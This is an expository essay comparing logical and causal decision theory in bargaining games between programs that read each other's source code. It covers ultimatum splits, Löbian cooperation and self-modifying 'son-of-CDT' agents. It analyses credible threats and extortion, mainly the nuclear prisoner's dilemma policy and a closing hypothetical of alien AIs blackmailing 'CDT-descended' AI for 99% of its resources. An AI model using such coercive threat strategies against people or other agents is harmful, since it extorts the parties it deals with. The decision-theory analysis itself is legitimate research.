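# Logical and Causal Decision Theory in Bargaining Between Agents That Read Each Other's Source Code

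## The game, the two theories, and what reading source code changes

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the dominant academic view of rational choice, a rational agent picks the act with the best causal consequences and treats everything the act cannot causally affect as fixed. A small group of researchers, mostly in computer science, developed a newer family of views called logical decision theory (LDT). On these views, the agent should pick the best output for its decision procedure, taking into account every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure.

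Logical decision theory (LDT) and causal decision theory lead to the same action in most everyday choices. They differ when others act on predictions of what the agent will do. Bargainers often rely on such predictions, which can be unusually accurate when the bargainers are computer programs that can read each other's source code, the instructions a program runs. Defenders of LDT think their agent would get nearly all the money here. Critics doubt that it would, and they doubt that its success would prove much about rationality.

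### Two ways to divide ten dollars

The ultimatum game has two players and one round. The Proposer offers a split of $10. If the Responder accepts, both collect their shares, and if the Responder refuses, both get nothing. An offer is the Responder's share, in whole dollars from $1 to $9, so an offer of $3 leaves $7 for the Proposer. Both players care only about their own money and will never meet again, so neither gains from a reputation for toughness.

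In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop LDT, compares this to a used-car sale in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value, and the price determines how they split it. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 has in effect offered the seller $1 out of $10.

In the demand game, both players name a sum at the same time, again between $1 and $9. If the two sums total $10 or less, each player gets what they named; otherwise both get nothing. Demands of $5 and $5 are paid in full, as are $9 and $1, but $6 and $5 pay nothing. A player who is sure what the other will demand does best to demand the rest of the $10, for example $1 if the other will demand $9. Any two demands that total exactly $10 are therefore stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing theirs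 alone. The rules favour none of these nine pairs, whereas the ultimatum game favours the Proposer, because the Proposer moves first and the Responder can only answer.

### Causal decision theory and the one-dollar offer

The recipe for CDT, as Arbital's *Causal decision theories* gives it, is to imagine the world as it stands at the moment of action, change only the physical act, and run events forward from there. (Arbital was a wiki of explanatory articles.) In symbols, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

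EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a), s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and *s* is whatever the agent has observed. The operator do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models and stands for an intervention that sets the act to *a*, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT this way in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Philosophers have several other formulations, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these give the same recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions.

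The intervention matters because an act can be a sign of something it does not cause. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of carrying it, values being free of it at $100, and would get $1 of pleasure from petting the healthy cat in front of them. An onlooker who saw them pet the cat might raise the estimated chance of infection to 20%. But petting a healthy cat does not cause infection, so a causal decision theorist uses 10% for both options, values petting at $91 and not petting at $90, and pets the cat.

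A causal decision theorist in the Responder's role accepts an offer of $1, because neither answer can change the offer already made, and accepting brings $1 while refusing brings nothing. The same reasoning applies to every larger offer. A Proposer who knows this keeps the most by offering $1, so two causal decision theorists who know each other's theory split the money $9 to $1. An evidential decision theorist, who ranks acts by how good the news of them would be, also accepts the $1, because once the offer has arrived, refusing it is only news of getting nothing.

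The $1 offer is a reply to one sort of Responder, though, and a causal decision theorist will make a different offer to a different sort. Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates from one experiment with human subjects, and multiplying each by the Proposer's share gives what the Proposer can expect:

| Offer | Share of people who accept | Proposer's expected take |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
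| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A causal decision theorist offers $5 to a random member of this group. So CDT Proposers do take other people's refusals into account, but a CDT Responder cannot refuse an offer once it receives one.

### Logical decision theory and the hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea behind LDT with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet both show 7336, and it would be odd to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. The answers are linked because both depend on the same mathematical function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. The calculators' colours have no such link, so if both happen to be pink, it is not odd to imagine one of them green.

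An accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function as the agent, so its prediction is linked to the agent's choice in the same way the two answers are linked. LDT agents assume this link holds for every option they consider. They ignore mere correlation, so they pet the cat, as causal decision theorists do.

The general rule, as it stands in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, comes to this:

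choose the policy π that maximises Σ U(o) · P(Q = π ▷ o), then do π(s)

Q is the whole algorithm the agent is running. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, such as "accept $4 or more, refuse anything less". The symbol ▷ marks a supposition, so P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome *o* supposing that Q outputs π. The agent first chooses a policy, then looks up the action it gives for the actual observation *s*.

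Functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known member of the family. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a version reached a leading philosophy journal when Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argued that it handles counterexamples to both CDT and evidential decision theory. In the 2017 paper the FDT agent picks the *a* that maximises the expectation of its utility V:

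E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and *x* is the observation. This formula intervenes on the output of the function that produces the agent's act, whereas the CDT formula intervenes on the physical act itself. A CDT agent conditions on its observation as a fact about the world, while an FDT agent treats it as an input that determines which output of the function it is choosing. The equation selects single actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies and note that the difference shows up in some problems with several agents. It may well matter for a Responder with nine possible offers to answer.

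An *updateless* agent chooses a whole policy before making any observations and keeps to it afterward. The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the agent's promise to pay, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and will leave a liar behind. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

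A causal decision theorist who has reached the city would not pay, because the ride is over and paying would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. It already knows this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay. The updateless agent compares policies instead. If the driver errs 1% of the time in either direction, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. A policy of not paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The agent adopts the policy of paying, gets the ride, and pays in the city, even though it could keep the $1,000 without penalty.

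People resist this last step. The LDT agent reasons that the driver's prediction and its own behaviour in the city come from the same function, so a version of that function that refused to pay would most likely never have reached the city. It does not think that paying affects the past. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a critical post, grants that this is exactly the right way to choose for someone who wants only to do as well as possible by their starting beliefs. But it warns that those beliefs may be bad ones that the agent can then never escape, and that agents who commit themselves like this may coordinate worse with one another.

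### Supposing that an algorithm outputs what it does not

The LDT formula is incomplete because it requires agents to reason from impossible suppositions, and nobody has a general account of how to do that. If an algorithm outputs "accept" on some input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so it is as impossible for it to output "refuse" as for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend FDT, call this its main drawback relative to CDT.

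Two partial methods exist. One is to draw a causal graph with the algorithm's output as a node, then intervene on that node as Pearl does. This works for an agent facing an exact copy of itself, but there is no general procedure for drawing the graph, and Arbital's introduction for philosophers leaves open whether such graphs can represent much beyond the same algorithm running in two places. The other method is to give a proof system the supposition as a premise and see what follows. This method has been implemented in code, but it misbehaves in odd cases. One reason may be that anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so a false mathematical premise could prove too much.

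Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the difficulty affects fewer agents than it seems to. Most people do not know which algorithm they run, so they can ask what would happen if their algorithm, whichever it is, had given a different answer. That question supposes nothing impossible, because they might have been running a different algorithm. An agent that is certain of its own algorithm whatever it outputs cannot avoid the difficulty this way. Kocurek's likeliest example is an artificial agent with access to its own source code, which is the kind of agent the bargaining argument is about. Kocurek, who sides with CDT, believes the difficulty can be solved even for such agents, and sketches an approach without offering it as a complete theory.

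The more recent *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids the impossible suppositions. The agent starts with CDT's answer and departs from it only if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to find and check a match between its own decision process and a process in the world, such as a simulation of itself. Acting on the match must also be worthwhile after the agent allows for the chance that the match is an illusion.

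This may be enough for the simplest bargains. When a Proposer runs a copy of the Responder's program, the copy plainly matches the original, and asking what would happen if the Responder's policy were different just means putting a different policy into the copy. The gap in the theory matters more when the Proposer's program also analyzes how the Responder's program reasons about the Proposer.

### What it means to read another agent's code

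Economists and computer scientists study program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes several ways a program can use what it reads, with the Prisoner's Dilemma as the test case. In that two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

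The crudest way to use an opponent's source code is to compare it with one's own. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the two are identical. No defector can exploit it, but it defects against an opponent whose code differs by a blank line and behaves in exactly the same way.

A Proposer can instead simulate the Responder by running a copy of its program on each of the nine offers and recording the answers. This is straightforward if the Responder's program depends only on the offer, but if it also simulates the Proposer's program, each simulation contains another and the process never ends. The usual fix is for each program to skip the simulation with some small probability and act immediately. If that probability is 5%, the simulations nest 20 programs deep on average before one program acts and the results pass back up.

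A program can also search for proofs about its opponent without running the opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Here, S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". Arithmetic can prove that if S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate itself, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so both cooperate. Levine adds that a version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length also cooperates with its copy, provided the limit is high enough.

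So two programs can read each other without an infinite regress. That doesn't settle how they should share $10, because two bargainers have nine cooperative outcomes to choose from, whereas two FairBots have only one.

Finally, a player may recognise what kind of program the other player is and reason about it abstractly. If the Proposer sees that the Responder maximises causal expected utility, it can use the short argument about the dollar on the table to conclude that the Responder will accept it. Yudkowsky allows any of these methods, as long as each player knows the other's algorithm and both know that they know.

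### Why the Responder's policy matters before any offer

Suppose a Proposer who wants as much money as possible has read the Responder's code, and the code refuses anything below $4. Lower offers would earn the Proposer nothing. An offer of $4 earns $6, and higher offers earn less, so the Proposer offers $4. If the code accepted every offer, the Proposer would offer $1. The Responder's policy of refusing low offers therefore raises the Proposer's offer by $3 before the Responder has replied.

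An LDT Responder takes this effect into account. It expects $1 if its algorithm outputs "accept everything" and $4 if its algorithm outputs "refuse below $4". It doesn't treat a $1 offer as given when comparing these policies, because the offer depends on what the Proposer reads in the algorithm. The reasoning isn't specific to $4, and defenders of LDT extend it to thresholds as high as $9.

A CDT Responder can do the same arithmetic and agree that the stubborn policy would have been worth more. But by the time it has to answer, the Proposer has already read its code and made the offer, so the Responder accepts the dollar, as the Proposer could predict from the code. If the Responder could rewrite its code before the Proposer read it, CDT would recommend doing so, because the new code would cause a better offer.

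The effect does not depend on perfect knowledge. Let q be the Proposer's probability that the Responder refuses every offer below $4, and suppose that the Responder otherwise accepts any offer. Offering $1 has an expected value of $9 × (1 − q) to the Proposer, while offering $4 guarantees $6. The higher offer is better when q is greater than one third.

All of this assumes that the Proposer takes the Responder's policy as fixed and chooses the best response to it. A Proposer like this acts on what the Responder would do in cases that may never arise. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* treats such a Proposer as another player in a game, who can also have a policy.

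Defenders of LDT nevertheless make three claims, all of which critics dispute. The first is that when an LDT agent and a CDT agent bargain and can read each other's code, the LDT agent takes nearly everything. The second is that the LDT agent also takes nearly everything from whatever agent a CDT agent would build to act for it. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named for the built agent. The third is that the LDT agent's winnings count in favour of LDT as the correct account of rational choice. Schwarz (2018) rejects this inference in *On Functional Decision Theory* because irrational choosers sometimes end up richer than rational ones.

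## The case that a logical agent takes nearly everything from a causal agent

Yudkowsky argues that an LDT agent takes nearly everything from a CDT agent in the ultimatum game, whether it is the Proposer or the Responder. The Proposer case is easy to show, but it doesn't favor LDT over CDT, because a CDT Proposer would do just as well. The two theories differ in how they respond to an offer.

### Making the offer

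Suppose an LDT Proposer has read the code of a CDT Responder. It can choose an offer by searching for proofs, starting with the highest payoff. It first looks for a proof that some offer leaves it $10 and finds none, because the smallest offer is $1. It then looks for a proof that some offer leaves it $9. The Responder's code compares $1 for accepting with nothing for refusing, so the Proposer can prove that the Responder will accept $1. It then stops searching and makes that offer.

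A CDT Proposer would make the same offer after simulating the same Responder. Two CDT agents who play each other once in each role therefore get $10 each. If Yudkowsky is right, an LDT agent that plays a CDT agent once in each role gets $18, and the CDT agent gets $2. The LDT agent's extra $8 all comes from the game in which it is the Responder.

### Answering the offer

A Responder's policy accepts or refuses each of nine offers, so there are 512 possible policies. The CDT Proposer runs the Responder's program on all nine offers and picks the one that leaves it the most money, which is always the lowest offer the policy accepts. The LDT Responder knows this when it searches for a policy.

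1. It looks for a proof that some policy brings it $10. There is none, because no offer exceeds $9.
2. It moves down to $9 and considers the policy "refuse anything below $9". It supposes that its own algorithm outputs this policy.
3. On that supposition, the Proposer's simulation returns eight refusals and one acceptance.
4. The Proposer then compares nothing from any offer up to $8 with $1 from an offer of $9, so it offers $9.
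5. The policy accepts $9. The Responder now has its proof, so it stops searching and adopts the policy.

In Yudkowsky's account, the Proposer runs the Responder's program, finds this policy, and offers $9. The table shows what the Responder would have received under some of the other policies.

| Responder's policy | Proposer's best offer | Responder gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $1 | $1 | $9 |
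| Refuse below $4 | $4 | $4 | $6 |
| Refuse below $6 | $6 | $6 | $4 |
| Refuse below $8 | $8 | $8 | $2 |
| Refuse below $9 | $9 | $9 | $1 |
| Refuse everything | Any | $0 | $0 |

Only one of the 512 policies earns the Responder $9, because it has to refuse every smaller offer to get it. Half of the policies accept $1 and so earn $1. The maximum is $9 because offers must be in whole dollars. If the players could divide the money to the cent, the same search would stop at $9.99.

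The two programs avoid an infinite regress because the Responder proves things about the Proposer's code without running it. The Responder's proof search stops at the first success, so the Proposer's simulation of the Responder also stops.

The policy also covers offers the Responder expects never to see. If a $1 offer arrived anyway, the LDT agent would refuse it and get nothing, which a CDT agent could not do.

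### How reliable the search is

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes one of the odd cases in which proof search goes wrong. (UDT is updateless decision theory, another member of the LDT family.) In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Suppose a carelessly designed agent finds a proof that if it refuses offers below $9, it will get nothing. It therefore rejects that policy, which makes the condition false and the statement true. The agent loses the $9 even though it has made no logical error. A cap on the length of proofs can prevent this, but then the result depends on an arbitrary number in the code. The paper instead proposes giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. An agent with this device always takes the action that its formal system proves to be best, if there is one.

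*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that a proof-searching agent does at least as well as any rival decision rule written in the same logic, on two conditions. First, the agent's proof system must be strong enough to prove what the rival would do and what payoff the rival would get. Second, the payoff must depend only on which action the agent takes, not on how the agent chose it. A Proposer meets the second condition if it looks only at the Responder's nine answers, but not if it offers less to LDT agents because they are LDT agents. The $9 policy is therefore about as secure as any result in this field, as long as the Proposer responds only to the Responder's answers.

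### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Arbital extends the argument to a prisoner's dilemma with many rounds. In each round, both players get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Two CDT agents who know the number of rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will defect in all of them. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. If they don't know when the game will end, this reasoning has no last round to start from. The players then have to settle how to share the gains from cooperating, which makes the game a kind of ultimatum game.

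In Arbital's example, the LDT agent adopts a policy that the CDT agent can read. As long as the CDT agent cooperates in every round, the LDT agent cooperates in two rounds out of three. If the CDT agent defects even once, the LDT agent defects for the rest of the game. The CDT agent gets $2 + $2 + $0 = $4 every three rounds by cooperating, compared with $3 if both always defect, so it cooperates. The LDT agent gets $2 + $2 + $3 = $7.

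This works only if the CDT agent expects a fairly long game. It is most tempted to defect in the second of the two cooperative rounds, when defecting would earn it $3 immediately and the next round is due to pay it nothing. If every round has the same chance of being followed by another, the CDT agent keeps cooperating only when that chance is at least about 83%, which corresponds to an average game of about six rounds. In a very long game, the LDT agent could ask for more. The CDT agent does better than it would under mutual defection as long as the LDT agent cooperates in slightly over half of the rounds. At that limit, the LDT agent averages nearly $2.50 a round and the CDT agent barely more than $1.

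Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that have the same effect without using LDT. They show that player X can force its gains over mutual defection to be a fixed multiple of player Y's, whatever Y does. With Arbital's payoffs and a multiple of four, X can do this by cooperating with probability two thirds if Y cooperated in the last round, and defecting if Y defected. Each time Y cooperates, it gives up $1 immediately and gains an average of $1.33 in the next round, because X's cooperation is worth $2 to it. Y therefore earns the most by always cooperating, and over three rounds X averages $7 and Y averages $4, as in Arbital's example.

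Press and Dyson add that Y gains nothing by resisting if X has set its strategy and "gone to lunch". But if X is still watching and might relent, Y can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. A CDT agent can resist in this way too, because in a repeated game its refusal now may cause X to offer more later. The split of $7 to $4 therefore holds only if the CDT agent sees from the code that the LDT agent will never relent.

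### The nuclear prisoner's dilemma

Arbital's other example adds a third move to a single round of the same game. Either player can press a button marked "Nuke", which makes both lose $100. The CDT agent moves first, and the LDT agent sees that move before making its own.

If the second player were also a CDT agent, it would defect whatever the first player did, since defecting pays it $1 more than cooperating. The first player would foresee this and defect as well, and each would get $1. A threat to press the button would not change this. The first player would not believe it, because once the first player had defected, pressing the button would turn the second player's $1 gain into a $100 loss.

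An LDT agent chooses among policies that give a reply to each of the three possible first moves. The best it can hope for is $3, which requires the CDT agent to cooperate while it defects. The CDT agent gets nothing in that case, so it will cooperate only if defecting would be even worse. The search therefore settles on this policy:

| CDT agent's move | LDT agent's reply | CDT agent gets | LDT agent gets |
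|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | $0 | $3 |
| Defect | Nuke | −$100 | −$100 |
| Nuke | Nuke | −$100 | −$100 |

The CDT agent reads the policy, sees that cooperating costs it the least, and cooperates.

This result is harsher than the other two because the CDT agent ends up with $1 less than it would have had against an opponent that made no threats. When it gives up $9 of the $10, it is still $1 better off than with no deal, and in the repeated game it gains $1 every three rounds.

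The threat is also much riskier for the LDT agent. If the CDT agent misreads the policy and defects with probability e, the LDT agent's expected payoff is $3 × (1 − e) − $100 × e, or $3 − $103e. Always defecting would earn it at least $1, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of a misreading is below about 2%. Arbital concedes that a cleverer opponent could use a similar threat against an LDT agent that follows the formula as written.

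### What the argument assumes

The $9 result holds only if the Proposer reads the Responder's code accurately, the Responder knows that it does, and the Proposer treats the Responder's policy as fixed. It also requires that neither player had an earlier chance to commit itself. Each of these conditions can fail, with different effects.

Reading code accurately is hard in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let programs read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a successor tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. Proofs about programs have become easier since then. Levine reports that researchers have formalised proof-based program games in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked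 proofs, and have built an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. But programs that reason by proof are much easier to analyse than whatever a tournament entrant chooses to submit.

A Proposer that is unsure whether the Responder means its threshold may pay less than $9. It will meet a threshold of $k only if it thinks the chance that the Responder means it is greater than (k − 1)/9. That chance must be above one-third for a threshold of $4, about 44% for $5 and about 89% for $9. If an LDT Responder knew that the Proposer was only 80% convinced, it would do best to hold out for $8. Arbital's claim that the LDT agent gets the full $9 therefore covers only the case where the CDT agent is certain that it is dealing with an LDT agent, and the LDT agent knows this.

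If the LDT agent does not know whether the Proposer has read its code, holding out for $9 may cost it money. Suppose that Proposers who haven't read the code offer $5, as they would to a random person. Refusing everything below $9 brings $9 from a reader and nothing from a non-reader, whereas refusing everything below $5 brings $5 from both. The higher demand is better only if the chance of facing a reader is above 5/9 (about 56%). The LDT agent can't avoid this tradeoff by accepting both $5 and $9, because a reader would see that it accepts $5 and offer only that.

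The LDT agent also has to know that its opponent is a CDT agent. *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* is a fable about agents who demand $9 from their causally reasoning cousins in the demand game. One commenter asked what would stop the cousins from hiding the visible differences that identify them. They can't disguise themselves if each agent can read the other's full source code, but disguise is an obvious defence when agents can see less than that.

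The result depends most on the assumption that the CDT agent treats the other agent's policy as fixed. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* explains that the CDT Proposer doesn't think it can change how the Responder will reason, so it takes the demand for $9 as given. The LDT Responder holds out for $9 because it has proved that this particular Proposer will pay. Against a Proposer that offered $5 no matter what it read, the Responder would look for a proof that some policy brings $9, then $8, and so on, and would find none until it reached $5, which it would accept. Against a Proposer that always offered $1, it would accept $1. When both players are LDT agents, neither can take the other's policy as given, and nobody has derived from first principles what they should do.

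Timing can reverse the result. Suppose that, before the Responder reads its code, a CDT Proposer could replace that code with a program that offers everyone $1. CDT would recommend the change if the Proposer expected it to cause the Responder to accept $1. The LDT Responder would then have no policy that could change the offer, so by the reasoning just given it would accept the dollar. Defenders of LDT answer that their agent would still refuse if it knew that a CDT agent had built the program, which is the claim about successors.

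### Commitment without a separate act

An ordinary bargainer can also win $9 by committing publicly before the other side moves. Suppose a CDT Responder signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party $10 if it ever accepts less than $9. Accepting a $1 offer would leave it $9 worse off, so it would refuse, and a Proposer who had seen the contract would offer $9. Without the contract the Responder would get $1, so it should be willing to pay up to $8 for it.

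This is consistent with CDT. Schwarz describes a stronger kind of commitment, called binding, in which people turn their future selves into automatons that carry out the plan without deciding anything. He considers it uncontroversial that people should bind themselves before a prediction is made if they can benefit from it.

Unlike a CDT agent, an LDT agent does not need to sign a contract in advance to commit to refusing low offers. A CDT agent that faces the ultimatum game without warning has missed its chance to commit, so it gets $1. An LDT agent in the same position refuses low offers because its decision rule requires it, and a Proposer that can read the rule knows this before making an offer. Arbital describes the difference by saying that LDT agents never wish their future selves would decide differently.

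CDT agents often wish to restrict their own later choices, and this can cost them money. Arbital's example uses Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them. But a CDT agent that knew about the problem in advance would pay $10 for a guard to threaten to shoot it if it took both. After the prediction, if it unexpectedly got the chance, it would pay another $10 to send the guard away. An LDT agent would take only the closed box and pay neither fee.

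How much this adds depends on the game. In the demand game, a CDT agent can win $9 by announcing that it will demand $9, provided that the other player believes it. If the other player responds by demanding $1, then demanding $9 is the announcer's best move, so it has no reason to back down. The heroine of *Funk-tunul's Legacy* wins this way, by telling her cousins beforehand that she will name 9. A commenter objected that she wins by being better at manipulating them, and that any of the cousins would have done the same on noticing that it worked. That objection is a good one for the demand game, but it is weaker for the ultimatum game and the nuclear dilemma, where the threat is to do something that would hurt the agent making it. An LDT agent can make such a threat credible without a device that commits it to following through, which a CDT agent would need.

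Even LDT agents might want contracts outside these idealised games. Arbital notes that other people may be unsure which algorithm an agent is running, and that public commitments help to convince them.

### The causal decision theorist's reply

A defender of CDT can accept all of these figures and deny that the CDT agent made a mistake. By the time the Proposer chooses, it faces a Responder that will refuse anything below $9. Eight of the nine possible offers would bring it nothing, so it makes the ninth, which brings it $1. One of the cousins in *Funk-tunul's Legacy* says that against opponents who always name 9, the cousins already play their best strategy by naming 1, and "there's no way to do better." Yudkowsky himself grants that, on CDT's own terms, there is nothing to do with such an opponent except hand over nearly all the money.

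On this view, the LDT agent profits because of the situation the CDT agent was put in, much as a robber profits because he has a gun. Schwarz's point that irrational choosers sometimes end up richer than rational ones applies here.

Defenders of LDT answer that this reply takes the $9 demand as given. The Responder held out for $9 only because it had examined the Proposer's code and proved that the Proposer would pay. If the Proposer's code had offered $5 regardless of the Responder's code, the same Responder would have accepted $5. The Proposer therefore faces the $9 demand partly because it is ready to give in, and a theory that ignores this connection will keep producing agents that face such demands.

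The CDT agent can agree with this. It may wish its code had been different, but it can't change what the Responder has already read, and giving in still earns it $1 more than refusing. Both sides would pay $9 to an opponent whose demand was simply a fact of nature, like a poor yield from a field. They disagree about whether to treat a demand the same way when the opponent worked it out by studying the agent.

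## The case that the weakness passes to whatever a causal agent builds

Before the bargaining starts, a CDT agent that expects to lose $9 out of every $10 to LDT agents could try to build a tougher agent to bargain for it, or rewrite its own code, which amounts to the same thing. CDT allows this because building something is an act with consequences like any other. Defenders of LDT claim that this wouldn't prevent the loss, because the CDT agent would choose to build a successor that also pays.

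### The standard case for a tougher delegate

Economists have studied this escape for decades, and in ordinary bargaining it works. Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by losing the freedom to back down, for example by sending a delegate who has visible instructions and no power to change them. Derek Parfit retold a case of Schelling's in which the bargainer changes himself instead of sending a delegate. A robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. The robber can see that threats no longer move the man, so he has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug was rational, even though it made the man irrational.

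*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that when players act through delegates whose contracts everyone can see, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their plan at any point, including points the game never reaches. Every split that uses up the $10 is Pareto optimal, so suitable contracts could produce a split of $9 to $1 in either player's favour.

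A Responder could get $9 by fining its delegate for accepting any less, much as it could by signing a contract with a third party. But the Proposer could also hire a delegate, and the theorem does not determine which of them gets the $9.

Delegation is less dependable when the other side can't see it. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which it still helps, depending on whether the delegate works under incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. But in an ultimatum game experiment in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), Responders who delegated unobserved got a smaller share, because people expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer.

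A program that anyone can read is as visible as any contract, so a CDT builder should do well against an opponent who reads the successor's code before deciding how to respond. The claim that the successor inherits the weakness is about opponents who made up their minds by studying the builder.

### Why a causal agent would not build a logical one

If LDT agents do so well, a CDT agent might turn itself into one. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, held that a causal decision-maker would choose to imitate one that uses timeless decision theory, an early member of the LDT family, on "a large class of problems". That class excludes problems where the CDT agent's new code has no effect on the relevant prediction.

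Arbital illustrates the exception with a CDT agent that gains the power at 7am to rewrite its code and will face the two boxes of Newcomb's problem at 9am. If the predictor scans the agent at 8am, the new code causes the prediction. Code that takes only the closed box then earns $1,000,000, and code that takes both boxes earns $1,000, so the agent writes code that takes one box.

If the predictor scanned the agent at 6am, the contents of the closed box are already settled. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. Code that takes one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and code that takes both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The agent therefore writes an exception into its new code to take both boxes if the prediction came from a scan made before 7am. The predictor foresaw this at 6am and left the closed box empty, so the successor collects $1,000.

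Arbital calls the resulting agent *son-of-CDT*. It uses LDT for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for correlations formed before. Because this one rule covers every problem the successor will face, the builder doesn't need to list them. Oddly, in a prisoner's dilemma, the successor cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7am but defects against one made before, even if the earlier clone has since rewritten itself in the same way and both now run the same decision theory.

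*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that whether a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate can depend on when it gets the chance. The agent knows that someone will copy it and that it will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, with $2 each for mutual cooperation and $1 each for mutual defection. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate and expects $2 instead of $1. If the copies can rewrite themselves only afterwards, each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, so neither changes and both defect. The agent wants the same things in both cases, but it counts the other player's move as an effect of its choice only before the copying.

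The 7am cutoff is a simplification, because the builder cares only about whether its new code will cause the prediction. If a distant agent bases its prediction on a copy of the original code at noon, the new code has no influence on that agent's prediction, even though noon is after 7am.

Porter suggested in *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that a CDT agent able to modify itself could deal with most problems of this kind. One commenter flatly disagreed, writing that a CDT agent can't remove the exception by further self-modification because it is against such an agent's nature to try. Each time it considers the change, it calculates that removing the exception would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

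Some people dispute this account of what CDT would build. One LessWrong commenter imagined a CDT agent that wants to maximize paperclips and can keep control, hand it to the 7am hybrid, or hand it to a full LDT agent. The commenter argued that the CDT agent should choose the LDT agent, because doing so would cause more resources to be gathered in problems where the correlation predates the handover. When questioned, the commenter conceded that the argument assumed that starting a successor would make the predictor predict again. Whether that happens depends on the problem, not on CDT.

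Even when the predictor predicts again, the full LDT agent only ties with the hybrid. The new prediction is an effect of the new code, so the hybrid also takes one box and gets $1,000,000. When the predictor keeps its old prediction, the builder expects the hybrid to earn $1,000 more. The builder therefore expects the hybrid never to do worse, provided that predictors respond only to what the successor would do. If the builder expected predictors to reward a particular kind of code, it would build that kind.

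Another LessWrong exchange concerned how much control the builder has. One participant saw no reason for a CDT agent to write the exception, since a predictor who scanned it at 6:59 would know what it was going to do at 7:00. Another replied that the CDT agent ignores this because its decision at 7:00 has no effect on a scan made at 6:59. The first participant then noted an ambiguity in what the builder can choose. If it can only choose between whole theories, and expects many predictions to be based on its new code, it may well choose LDT. If it can dictate what its successor does in each situation, it writes the exception. An agent that can rewrite its own source code has the second kind of control.

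### An early warning about descendants

Defenders of LDT saw early on that the exception could harm the agent. In comments on LessWrong, Yudkowsky warned that an agent with a 7am cutoff would do badly if it met an alien AI that wanted to cooperate with it, and worse if the alien wanted to blackmail it. Another participant described a possible form of blackmail in which the aliens modify themselves to start a war with any "CDT-descended" AI that refuses to hand over 99% of its resources, even if the war would destroy both sides.

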